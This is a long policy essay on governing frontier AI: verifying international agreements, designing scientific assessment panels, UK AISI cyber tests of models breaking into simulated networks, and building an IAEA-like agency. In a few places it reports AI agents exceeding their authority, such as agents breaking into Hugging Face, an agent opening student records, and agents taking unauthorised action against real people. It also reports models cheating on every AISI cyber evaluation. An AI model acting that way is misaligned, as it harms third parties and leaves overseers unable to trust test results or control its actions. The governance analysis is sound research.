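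*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, explains that the many proposed ways of checking compliance do not yet form a working system because researchers have rarely examined how to combine them or put them into practice. A badly designed combination could create new weaknesses. For instance, a network monitor helps only if someone has confirmed that the chips behind it are the declared ones.

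*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record the data passing in and out of a group of AI chips, so that both sides could check it later. The device is meant for rivals that would not trust equipment made by each other, but so far it exists only as a schematic design. It would also supply only raw evidence, and further methods would be needed to show that the recorded work matched what the developer had declared and complied with the agreement.

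Rules on research would be harder to check than rules on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers requiring inspectors to review training methods and data, but concludes that the techniques for confirming which data went into a model need more work. These reviews would also cover only the chips that inspectors already monitor. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq, and the remedy would probably be similar too. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. An employee who knows of an undeclared project may be more useful to inspectors than power monitoring.

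Governments can test equipment before they agree on a treaty. Daley recalls the Group of Scientific Experts, who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. AI changes too fast for a programme of that length, so he proposes short rounds of tests that could begin unofficially. For example, American and Chinese engineers could try to measure the same training run with the same instruments and publish how much their results differed, without either government first promising any restraint.

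### Trade and military secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors sometimes needed to visit the site, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

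Daley expects the same conflict over AI. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a country could expand its computing in a crisis, and how a leading company organises its most valuable work. Analysts with better AI could later extract more from the stored records. A government that fears this will offer less information, and its rival, left less certain, will demand more access. Better instruments will not necessarily help, because they can also be better tools for spying.

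He proposes designing each check to separate the answer from the secrets around it and to let the inspected country see exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits nobody has shown this to work against a determined state. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more confident. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and that developers can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

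Both may be right, because they are discussing different problems. Cryptography can protect the contents of a record, but the number and timing of records may still reveal information. Cryptography also cannot determine how much uncertainty a president or general will accept.

Protecting trade secrets looks like the easier half of the problem. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited private chemical plants since the late 1990s, under procedures that let the hosts protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty. An AI company could similarly show an inspector the records of a safety test while withholding its customers' data and the details of its training method.

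Military data centres are harder to check. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, from the same draft treaty, accepts that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any international monitoring of their sites, and would let the agency use less invasive methods there. This concession might persuade more governments to sign, but the sites where a government has the strongest reasons to build powerful models in secret would get the least scrutiny. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together for sensitive computing. These might suit a joint safety test, but armies seem unlikely to run their most secret models in them.

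### Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint

Whether imperfect verification is good enough depends on how much a government could gain by cheating. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published the next day, adds a model for carrying out that restraint. Governments would constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, in ways that others could verify, report and independently audit. The website Just Security published both articles in November 2026.

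A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when restraint would be rational. If two countries both hold back, each gets three points. If both race, each gets one. If only one races, it gets four and the other gets nothing. Without inspections, racing is the rational choice for each country whatever the other does, so both race and end up with one point instead of three.

Inspections can change that. Suppose they expose a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to start racing too, which leaves each with one point. Cheating then earns an average of 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, points, which is less than the three points from restraint when *d* is above one-third. A country that expects its rival to hold back would therefore do better to hold back as well, even if inspectors would miss 60% of violations.

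The detection rate inspectors need depends on how much a country's leaders value winning alone. If they value it at ten points, cheating brings 10 − 9*d*, and inspectors need to detect it at least 78% of the time. No existing method can guarantee that rate for a secret project. If the leaders instead fear that a model built in haste would escape their own control, they might value winning alone at only two points. Restraint would then be rational even without inspections, provided that each side believed the other was also holding back.

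Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore plausible for governments that doubt they could win decisively or worry about what winning would bring. It is much less plausible for a government that expects a permanent advantage. Daley makes a similar point about monitoring, which a country that is behind might welcome and one that is ahead might refuse. Evidence of danger could affect the outcome as much as better instruments could, because it makes winning less attractive.

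The game also leaves out honest mistakes by inspectors. If they accuse a country that has kept its promise, its rival may resume racing for no reason. An agreement would need a way to investigate a suspicion before either side acted on it.

Their second claim, that outsiders can audit the process, fits the research on large data centres fairly well. A government could require a company to finish certain tests before it trains a larger model, report serious incidents within three days and have an independent team confirm the test results. Auditors could check the dates, test records and computing logs without understanding everything inside the model, which is more realistic than certifying that the model is safe.

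A company could follow every step and still build something dangerous, because the tests are unreliable. Auditors can also examine only the projects they know about. The approach should work best for large companies with established premises, many employees and foreign customers they could lose, and worst for a secret government project. Even at well-known companies, two kinds of AI model would be hard to check this way.

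### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for others to download and run. An agency can test the model without anyone's permission, but it cannot see when people run it on their own computers, connect it to new tools or train it further. Nuclear accounting does not help here because it relies on material that leaves one store having to arrive at another, whereas downloading a model copies the weights and leaves the original with the developer.

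A check is therefore really useful only before publication. A developer could submit the model to an approved laboratory, which would test it both as supplied and as users are likely to adapt it, with extra tools and further training. The agency would use reports of large training runs to identify which developers to expect. But if efficiency improved tenfold, developers below the threshold could produce equally capable models, and the agency might not learn of them until they were published.

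A hospital or university in a poor country can run an open-weight model without paying a foreign company for each use or sending its data abroad. These users would lose the most if an agency delayed every such model for six months. It would be more sensible to test for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and approve all other models quickly.

### Models that stay inside the company

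When a company keeps a model for its own use, it controls every copy and can switch them all off, but outsiders may not know that the model exists.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 belonged to this category, since OpenAI was still evaluating them. August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company found out. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

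August, who audits AI systems, describes a much smaller case at a university. An AI agent meant to answer general questions about the academic calendar had started opening students' personal records. It did nothing further with them, and the engineers fixed the fault when they saw the access logs. But nobody officially recorded the incident, because no rule required it. Most organisations August audits keep no record of such near misses.

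August proposes that developers register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a fixed legal deadline. August also proposes that independent auditors examine testing environments as well as released products. Registration would help with internal models only if "deployment" included a company's own use of them. The audits matter more because a dangerous agent can do harm during a test. An auditor could compare what the agents were supposed to do with their logged actions, without seeing the weights.

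Existing law does not go this far. August notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, and that even then it will not cover near misses that cause no harm. The EU's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models also concern serious incidents.

An agency would learn little about a company's internal models from outside. Running a finished model, like training one, takes chips and electricity, but a power meter cannot show whether the model is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. The commentary on the draft treaty's *Article VII* leaves unclear how hard it would be to monitor models in use. For now, inspectors would have to rely on access to the company's logs, a legal duty to report, and employees who are free to speak.

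Reports of training compute would still give the agency a starting point. If a company declared a training run of 10²⁶ operations in January and had released nothing by June, the agency's staff would know that the company probably had a large new model and could ask what it was using the model for.

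## How a cyber and AI panel would reach its findings

An agency that learned of a powerful unreleased model would still need experts to judge how dangerous it was. The Stimson Center's 2023 proposal gave this work to a panel, but did not explain how its members would reach agreement or whether governments could change their findings. Existing scientific bodies differ greatly on both points. Computer security is a good subject for comparing them because the evidence about AI's hacking abilities changed so much during 2026.

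### How the IPCC writes a report

Under the IPCC's written procedures (IPCC, 2013), an assessment starts with a scoping meeting to draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers nominate the participants. After the meeting, the member governments decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the report's scope, outline, schedule and budget.

Scientists write the text. Governments and observer organisations suggest authors, and the elected officers of each working group choose from those lists and from other experts they know of. Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed research. They may use unpublished material if they can justify it and reviewers can see it. Where experts disagree and both positions have significant scientific support, the authors must present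 both.

Other experts then review the first draft, normally for eight weeks and never for less than six. The authors revise it and send the second draft to both experts and governments for at least eight more weeks of review. When the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with an objection.

Governments have the most influence at the final stage, over the Summary for Policymakers, the short part that most officials will read. Their representatives meet the authors and go through it line by line until they agree on every sentence. According to an IPCC fact sheet on approval (2024), the authors take part to keep each change consistent with the science in the full report. Governments accept the full report without debating each line. Afterwards, the authors may change the chapters only to correct minor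 errors or match the approved summary.

### What approval gains and costs

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can hardly dismiss its findings at the next round of negotiations. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who analysed revisions to these summaries, say that scientists and governments jointly own the knowledge as a result. They also found that government review generally lengthened the summaries, by 17% or more. So governments usually add more than they remove, but an added qualification can weaken a finding as much as a deletion can.

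EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* gives a less flattering account of one approval session, in which delegates from 195 countries spent a week arguing over the summary of the IPCC's most recent synthesis report. Observers from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only media outlet allowed in the room, reported that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary's message.

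Line-by-line approval of a report on AI would invite the same kind of bargaining. If the scientists wrote that no known method could reliably control highly autonomous agents, a government with a large AI industry might ask them to add "in some circumstances". The sentence would still be true, but a minister could conclude from it that the problem was minor. Because approval requires consensus, the scientists might have to accept the change or lose the sentence.

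The process is also slow. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, say a typical IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. On that schedule, governments would have agreed on the outline of an AI report due in 2026 before ChatGPT was released to the public.

### Leaving the text to scientists

The International AI Safety Report leaves the final decision on its text to its chair. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and appointed Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record their disagreement, but could not vote on the text. The writers presented an interim version in May 2024 and published the first full report in January 2025.

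Ireland's representative thought the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative" and published a short dissent. The report still came out on time, and readers could see both its findings and the objection. Under the IPCC's rules, the same objection could have delayed the summary until the authors changed it.

Pouget and colleagues also describe the report's limitations. It covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, although many governments care at least as much about the benefits. A few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government alone set the procedures. A government that had no part in such a report can easily ignore it. The writers used only published sources and had no way to use classified information or confidential company data.

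The UN Scientific Panel has a wider membership, but it also leaves the text to experts, as does the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments supply data to UNSCEAR and review its drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly later acknowledges its reports in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well. Radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR stays away from safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. AI changes rapidly, and experts on it cannot avoid economic questions.

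### A council that could amend the report

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to keep some government involvement without the delays. They published their design while UN members were still negotiating the panel's terms. It would have had three levels:

- A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the experts and the annual report.
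- A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write that report.
- Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 specialists, would supply the material. They would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and development.

The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. With all 40 states voting, an amendment would need 27 votes, so even a dozen governments acting together could not weaken a sentence. A state that lost the vote could add a footnote explaining its disagreement. Such a footnote might have been a more useful way for the United States to object than its vote against the UN Scientific Panel's members.

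The council would also have to approve the finished report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. Fourteen states could not amend the report on their own, but they could block its approval until others agreed to the changes they wanted, which gives a minority more power than the rule on amendments suggests. They could delay the official report this way, but most of its contents would already be public, because each working group would publish its findings as a preliminary draft before the council had any say.

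Morse and colleagues wanted the leading AI countries to sit on the council by custom, since a report without them would have little credibility. They accepted that a two-thirds vote departs from IPCC practice, and justified it by the need to finish a report every year. Such a vote would also produce weaker agreement, because a government that had lost on five amendments would feel much less bound by the text than one that had approved every line.

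UN members chose a simpler structure without the council of states. This gave the experts independence but denied governments the chance to argue over the evidence with the scientists present. Those arguments can be valuable because officials who have spent a week questioning a finding usually understand it.

### Two reports instead of one

The paper by Pouget and colleagues grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They argue that no single body can produce every kind of assessment governments need, because the requirements conflict. A report needs many participants to gain wide political support, but they slow it down. If it covers every country's concerns, it may lose depth and coherence. If it uses only peer-reviewed research, it will miss the latest results, which companies often keep to themselves.

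They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would write a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI, hosted by another organisation. The candidates for host were the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. But the institutes came from a small group of friendly and mostly rich countries, the OECD would struggle to include China as an equal, and the council depended on funding for individual projects.

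Dividing the work makes sense because hardly anyone could both negotiate a text with 193 governments and keep up with new models. But two reports could disagree, and governments would then cite whichever suited them. Pouget and colleagues suggested shared advisers and joint events to coordinate work on the reports, but warned against tying the publication of one to the other.

Governments have followed only part of this advice. Independent experts write both the International AI Safety Report and the UN's annual report. Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the panel that writes the second. Sharing a leader makes coordination easier but also makes the two reports less independent of each other than they appear. Governments endorse the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes those summaries hard for them to disown, but they do not endorse either of these reports that way.

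### From the weakest network to the hardest in eight months

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such network, "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

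The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute's staff worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute published the results on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

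| Condition | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with a design that experts had reviewed |
| Way in | A sequence of weaknesses that the testers had planted | No planted route |
| Defenders | None, and no penalty for setting off alarms | Automated controls, but no security team responding |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Access to internal systems, without login details |
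| Success | 3 of 10 runs | 23 of 23 completed runs by the two Astra models |

Both results have limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the safeguards OpenAI uses to stop customers from hacking with its models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access than the testers intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems, real users or internet connection. The December test therefore shows that both models could find their own way through a fairly secure network, a large advance on April, but not that either could enter a well-guarded company from outside and stay hidden.

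A yearly report would have missed most of this. An edition that stopped taking evidence at the end of March 2026 and came out on 1 July would have told governments that no model had ever finished The Last Ones. By the publication date, Mythos Preview had done so, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the institute's simulated attacks. The next edition, in July 2027, would have covered the Zero Energy result seven months late. The IPCC's review periods would have lengthened the delay. A draft sent to reviewers in mid-April would have come back from the second round in late July at the earliest, even with no time allowed for revision or approval.

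Forecasts also went out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A government that planned its 2026 defences around the November estimate would have expected task length to grow about 2.8 times over a year, while the February estimate implied growth of almost six times. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

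The delay matters more because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With a lag that short, attackers could be running a capability on their own computers before a yearly report had described it. AISI cautioned that this measurement did not show whether open models would soon match the latest jumps in closed models' capabilities.

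Anyone could read the British results online, but an international panel could still help officials interpret them. People had spent five months building the network, and nobody had timed human attackers on it. Yet some press coverage presented the fastest run, at five hours and 18 minutes, as if the model had done in five hours what took people five months. In a two-page brief, a panel could have corrected this, listed the test conditions and noted that the institute had not yet tried other companies' models on Zero Energy.

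The UN Scientific Panel can already supplement its annual report with such briefs. The briefs also need some review, because an error would spread as quickly as a correct finding. Three or four outside experts could check each brief within two weeks, and the annual report could correct it later if better evidence appeared.

### The UN's separate cyber talks

The UN already has separate negotiations on cybersecurity, which deal mainly with what governments do to one another through computers. An Open-ended Working Group, which every UN member could join, followed the six groups of governmental experts whose work the Stimson Center wanted to build on. It met from 2021 to July 2025, and in its final report, adopted by consensus, members agreed to replace it with a permanent Global Mechanism. Governments use the Mechanism, which also decides by consensus, to discuss threats, norms of responsible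 behaviour, international law and help for countries with weak defences.

Cybercrime has a separate treaty, which Russia proposed. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Its members must outlaw offences such as breaking into computers and help one another collect electronic evidence. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that governments could use the provisions on evidence for surveillance.

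Neither the Global Mechanism nor the convention has a scientific panel like the IPCC. Diplomats who discuss a new threat rely on their own governments' experts, and poorer countries may have none to send. A joint panel could give all the diplomats the same technical account. It could explain, for instance, which kinds of attack a model can carry out alone and which still need a skilled person. It could also tell a hospital's defenders which precautions would have stopped the models in the British tests.

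The British tests also needed experts from both fields. The institute's staff built Zero Energy with people who knew how companies defend their networks.

But a joint panel would bring in long-running disputes from the cyber talks. In 2017 a group of governmental experts broke up without a report because its members could not agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks, including how a victim may respond. The next year, the General Assembly set up two parallel processes, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. Russia has long wanted a new binding treaty, while the United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law.

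Accusations of state hacking would cause the most trouble. If hackers shut down a country's power grid, its government would want the panel to identify the attacker. The answer might depend on secret intelligence, and the accused state might have a citizen among the experts. Ukraine's complaint about a Russian member of the UN Scientific Panel shows how easily a member can come under suspicion, even when the subject is civilian AI. If governments also had to approve the text line by line, the accused state could veto the finding.

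Governments could reduce the risk by limiting the panel to assessing technical capability. Its experts could report that a model was able to carry out a certain kind of attack and leave governments to decide who was responsible. This division would work for most test results but would sometimes fail. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's website without instructions, as one did in Australia, the most useful technical finding is that nobody ordered it to, which is also a finding about responsibility.

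Merging the two subjects completely would probably do more harm than good. The UN Scientific Panel is not allowed to study military matters, while much of the Global Mechanism's work concerns what armed forces and intelligence agencies do. Extending the panel's mandate to cover both would reopen the compromise that let governments adopt it by consensus. A small joint group on AI-enabled attacks, with members from both fields and no role in naming the attackers, would avoid most of these problems. The group could leave out the Stimson proposal's other cyber subjects, such as blockchain.

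### Choosing the experts

People who understand the newest models often work for the companies that make them, and some of the best specialists in computer attacks work for intelligence agencies. A panel may be poorly informed without these experts but may not be trusted if it includes them.

Morse and colleagues would bar people who currently work for industry or government, including well-paid consultants, from the committee that writes the annual report. Former employees could still serve. The rule does not mention shares, although someone who left an AI company last year may still own stock in it worth more than a salary. A sensible panel would also ask about investments.

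The proposed rule would also exclude staff of the British institute, because it belongs to a government department, even though they ran the most informative cyber tests of the year. To compensate, the proposal would make the institute vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks, at the next level down. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could also include up to three experts with links to industry. Because the groups would decide by consensus, even one of these experts could hold up a finding. Under the proposal, the groups would print every credible position as a custom, which would prevent a deadlock as long as they could agree on which positions were credible.

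Companies would also have their own council, made up of large developers, small firms and businesses that use AI. Its members would meet the expert committee at least three times a year and comment on the draft, and they could add a footnote if they all agreed. Large and small companies often want different rules, so footnotes would probably be rare. A second council would represent civil society groups on the same terms.

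The UN Scientific Panel admits company employees who disclose their interests. This gives it more direct access to current knowledge, but disclosure does not stop someone from defending an employer. When a brief covers a single company's model, nobody with a financial interest in that company or a competitor should help draft it.

### Getting evidence that companies have not published

Even an impartial panel would need access to the evidence it was meant to assess. Before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were too strong to rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the company's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Outsiders had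 to rely on OpenAI's summary of the test results.

The IPCC's rule on unpublished material would not solve this problem, because a company would be unlikely to let hundreds of reviewers read its internal tests. The panel might also have to withhold evidence that climate scientists would publish, because a full account of how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack.

Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries, organisations that would receive confidential data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing the rest on. A participant in their workshop reported real interest from industry. Governments could encourage honest reporting by requiring it and protecting companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose. Safety institutes seem well suited to the role of intermediary. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November,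 before its release, and published its findings on 1 December. With an agreement in place, AISI could have given a panel a confidential summary before publication.

A panel might instead ask governments for the data. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes arrangements in which countries do most of the monitoring, and a UN body collates their reports and asks for more when necessary. The World Health Organization tracks epidemic risks this way. Such an arrangement would cost the UN little, but only a few governments have access to unreleased frontier models, and the most important of them, the United States, opposes the panel.

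The panel could also run its own tests, though this would be expensive and possibly dangerous. In 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It also found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an experienced government institute has these problems, a committee of part-time experts should leave the testing to others and judge the results.

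Most of this access is voluntary for now, so a company could share its reassuring results and withhold the rest. A panel cannot compel disclosure, but it can publish what it asked for, who supplied it and who refused. It could also state lower confidence in any conclusion that depended on evidence only the developer had seen. A company that wanted a more favourable assessment would then have a reason to let someone else check its results.

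## How an agency would be created, governed and paid for

Unlike a panel, an agency could demand evidence from companies if governments gave its staff a legal right to inspect their models, records and buildings. The quickest of the several ways to create an international body does not provide that right.

### Four legal routes

| Route | What it takes | Whom it binds | Inspectors | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
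| General Assembly resolution | A majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | Nobody, except that UN members must pay for whatever the UN budget covers | Only where a government invites them | None |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes | Any UN member the Council gives orders to | Yes, even without consent | Any of the five permanent members |
| Worldwide treaty organisation | Negotiation, signature and approval by each state | States that join | Yes, in member states, if the treaty provides for them | None, unless the treaty creates one |
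| Smaller treaty, open to others later | The same steps among fewer states | States that join | The same | None, unless the treaty creates one |

The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to set up subsidiary bodies by resolution. Governments created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue this way, 11 months after agreeing on them. They could set up an office the same way to collect incident reports, publish test methods and advise poorer countries, but a resolution could not give it the power to demand a developer's records.

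Such a resolution might also fail without a veto. Assembly decisions on the UN budget need a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. The mild draft on AI won 79 votes to 57, or 58%, in a committee vote in November 2026. An agency with only that much support would not get money from the UN budget.

The Security Council can give countries orders, as it did after the Gulf War of 1991, when it required Iraq to admit weapons inspectors. It could in principle order a country to open its AI laboratories, but the United States and China would each veto such an order against themselves.

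A treaty can provide for inspections in its member states, but it normally binds companies only through national law. For the United States to join, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve the treaty, so 34 of the 100 could block it. Congress would probably also have to pass a law requiring American developers to let inspectors in.

A treaty organisation can then sign an agreement with the UN. Specialized agencies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, do this through the UN's Economic and Social Council. The IAEA is not formally a specialized agency, and under its Statute its Board reports breaches directly to the Security Council. That link would suit an AI agency that might discover a dangerous secret project, though a permanent member of the Council could still veto any penalty.

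A small treaty can also provide for serious inspections. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and more than 40 others have joined since. Each of the original twelve could inspect any of the others' Antarctic stations at any time. But the treaty included both rivals from the start, which a small AI treaty probably would not, and neither had much to hide in Antarctica.

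Drafters can also create a veto by naming the countries whose approval a treaty needs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a list ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The IAEA's Statute avoided this by requiring 18 ratifications, including those of at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so no single power could block it.

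### How long the IAEA took

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the nuclear agency to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. VCDNP's history of the Board of Governors gives most of the later dates.

| Date | Step | Months since the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1955 | The United States, which has been drafting a statute with seven other countries, sends it to the Soviet Union | 20 |
| August 1955 | The draft goes to 84 governments, and 40 comment | 20 |
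| 27 February 1956 | Twelve countries start revising it in Washington | 27 |
| 20 September 1956 | A conference of 86 states opens in New York | 33 |
| 26 October 1956 | Seventy states sign the Statute | 35 |
| 29 July 1957 | The Statute comes into force | 44 |

Talks among a few governments took up most of the time. The large conference lasted only five weeks, partly because the 12 countries that had written the draft defended it together. The last stage also depended on a few governments. According to the United Nations Treaty Series (1957), Brazil, Canada, Australia and France deposited their ratifications on the day the Statute came into force.

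At the same pace, an AI agency that began with the leaders' call of September 2026 would open in May 2030. If training methods kept doubling in efficiency every year, developers could by then train a model as capable as today's with about a twelfth of the computing power. Inspections might start even later, as the IAEA's did.

Governments can move faster when they ask less of each other. WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, but its members did not have to agree on inspections. Negotiators at the UN Atomic Energy Commission had worked on inspections for six years before the commission closed in 1952.

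The IAEA's founders also set up a Preparatory Commission of 18 states to work in the months before ratification. It began on the day the Statute opened for signature. It could hire staff, plan the first budget and study technical problems, and it could pay for this with a UN loan or advances from governments. A similar commission for AI could write test methods and train inspectors while parliaments debated the treaty.

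### What the founders traded

The countries most advanced in nuclear technology got Board seats they could expect to keep. Producers of uranium and other raw materials got rotating seats. Belgium, a leading producer, argued that without such countries "there would be no Agency". Poorer countries got a vote in the General Conference, a share of the elected Board seats, and a promise of materials, equipment and training.

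*The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a study on the website of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes Soviet leaders as sceptical of Eisenhower's speech. They still hoped for political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy. They pressed for the agency to have close ties with the UN and supported India and other developing countries that opposed safeguards.

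The opponents won an important limit on inspections. The Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need, but only for projects that the agency assists and activities that governments ask it to cover. A country could therefore join without opening all its nuclear sites. The wider duty to accept inspections came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An AI agency could offer a similar bargain by providing computing power, trained staff and tested models to countries that accept its rules. The offer would have to be generous, because a government can already buy chips or download a model without joining. The IAEA had the same difficulty. Its founders expected it to store and distribute nuclear material, but most countries bought what they needed directly from suppliers.

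Seats for suppliers would raise the problem of Taiwan's status. The Netherlands would have a strong claim because of ASML, but so would Taiwan because of the chipmaker TSMC. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would almost certainly refuse to sit beside it. In 1956 the IAEA's founders argued over whether to invite the government in Taipei or the one in Beijing. Beijing took over China's seat in the early 1970s, but the IAEA has continued to inspect nuclear plants in Taiwan since then. An AI agency could perhaps inspect Taiwan's chip factories in the same way.

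### Choosing the members and counting their votes

An agency open to every country can warn all of them about an incident, and its rules will have a better claim to apply everywhere. A club of countries with frontier developers could agree sooner and would have to trust fewer people with secrets. Governments could combine the two by opening membership to all countries and negotiating separate inspection agreements with the few where developers train the largest models. The United States and China would still have to sign those agreements.

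Each member country has one vote in the IAEA's General Conference, as does each of the 35 countries on its Board. The outgoing Board designates 13 of the Board's members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22, mostly by region. Most Board decisions need a simple majority, so if everyone votes, 18 countries can declare another in breach of its safeguards agreement, and neither the United States nor China can veto the decision.

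Giving each country one vote in a single assembly would be simpler, and most governments would consider it fairer. But countries that together pay only a small part of the budget could then outvote the countries whose laboratories the inspectors want to enter. The United States and China would be unlikely to join on such terms.

Reserving seats for countries with advanced AI would require a way to measure how advanced each country is. The United States and China would qualify on any measure, but the next eight places would be hard to award. Britain might want to count testing expertise, South Korea memory chips and the United Arab Emirates data centres. In 1956 Egypt said that countries claiming a seat for nuclear superiority should have to prove it. In 1988 an IAEA working group tested six formulas for dividing the seats and reported "the futility of adopting any single factor".

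Regional seats require a list of which country belongs to which region, and the IAEA never adopted one. Each regional group decides whom to admit, and member states outside every group cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan tried for more than 30 years to join a group. In 2025 it threatened to contest a seat that the Philippines expected to win, and the Far East group let it in. An AI agency's founders could avoid this problem by putting the list in the treaty.

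Companies and civil society could have a formal role too. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and each delegate votes separately. Companies can take part in the International Telecommunication Union's technical work but cannot vote with its member states. The Union's arrangement would suit an inspectorate better, because a developer's engineers know what a test can show but should not vote on whether their employer has passed it.

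### The case made by developing countries

During the 1956 negotiations, India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board. He said this would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it.

The first elections gave him some support. Africa and the Middle East formed a single region. South Africa, then under apartheid, took the region's seat for the most advanced country, and Egypt won the region's elected seat. Several delegations believed they had an unwritten promise of a second elected seat for the region, but Morocco, its other candidate, lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment to give the region more seats, but at the same meeting it again elected no African country to the Board. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". The amendment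 came into force in 1963.

In 1999 governments approved an amendment to enlarge the Board further, but it is still not in force. Two-thirds of the members must accept it, which in 2025 meant 120 countries, and only 68 had done so. About one country a year has accepted it since 2017, while new members have raised the number required by about 1.3 a year since 2007. If both rates continue, the amendment will never come into force.

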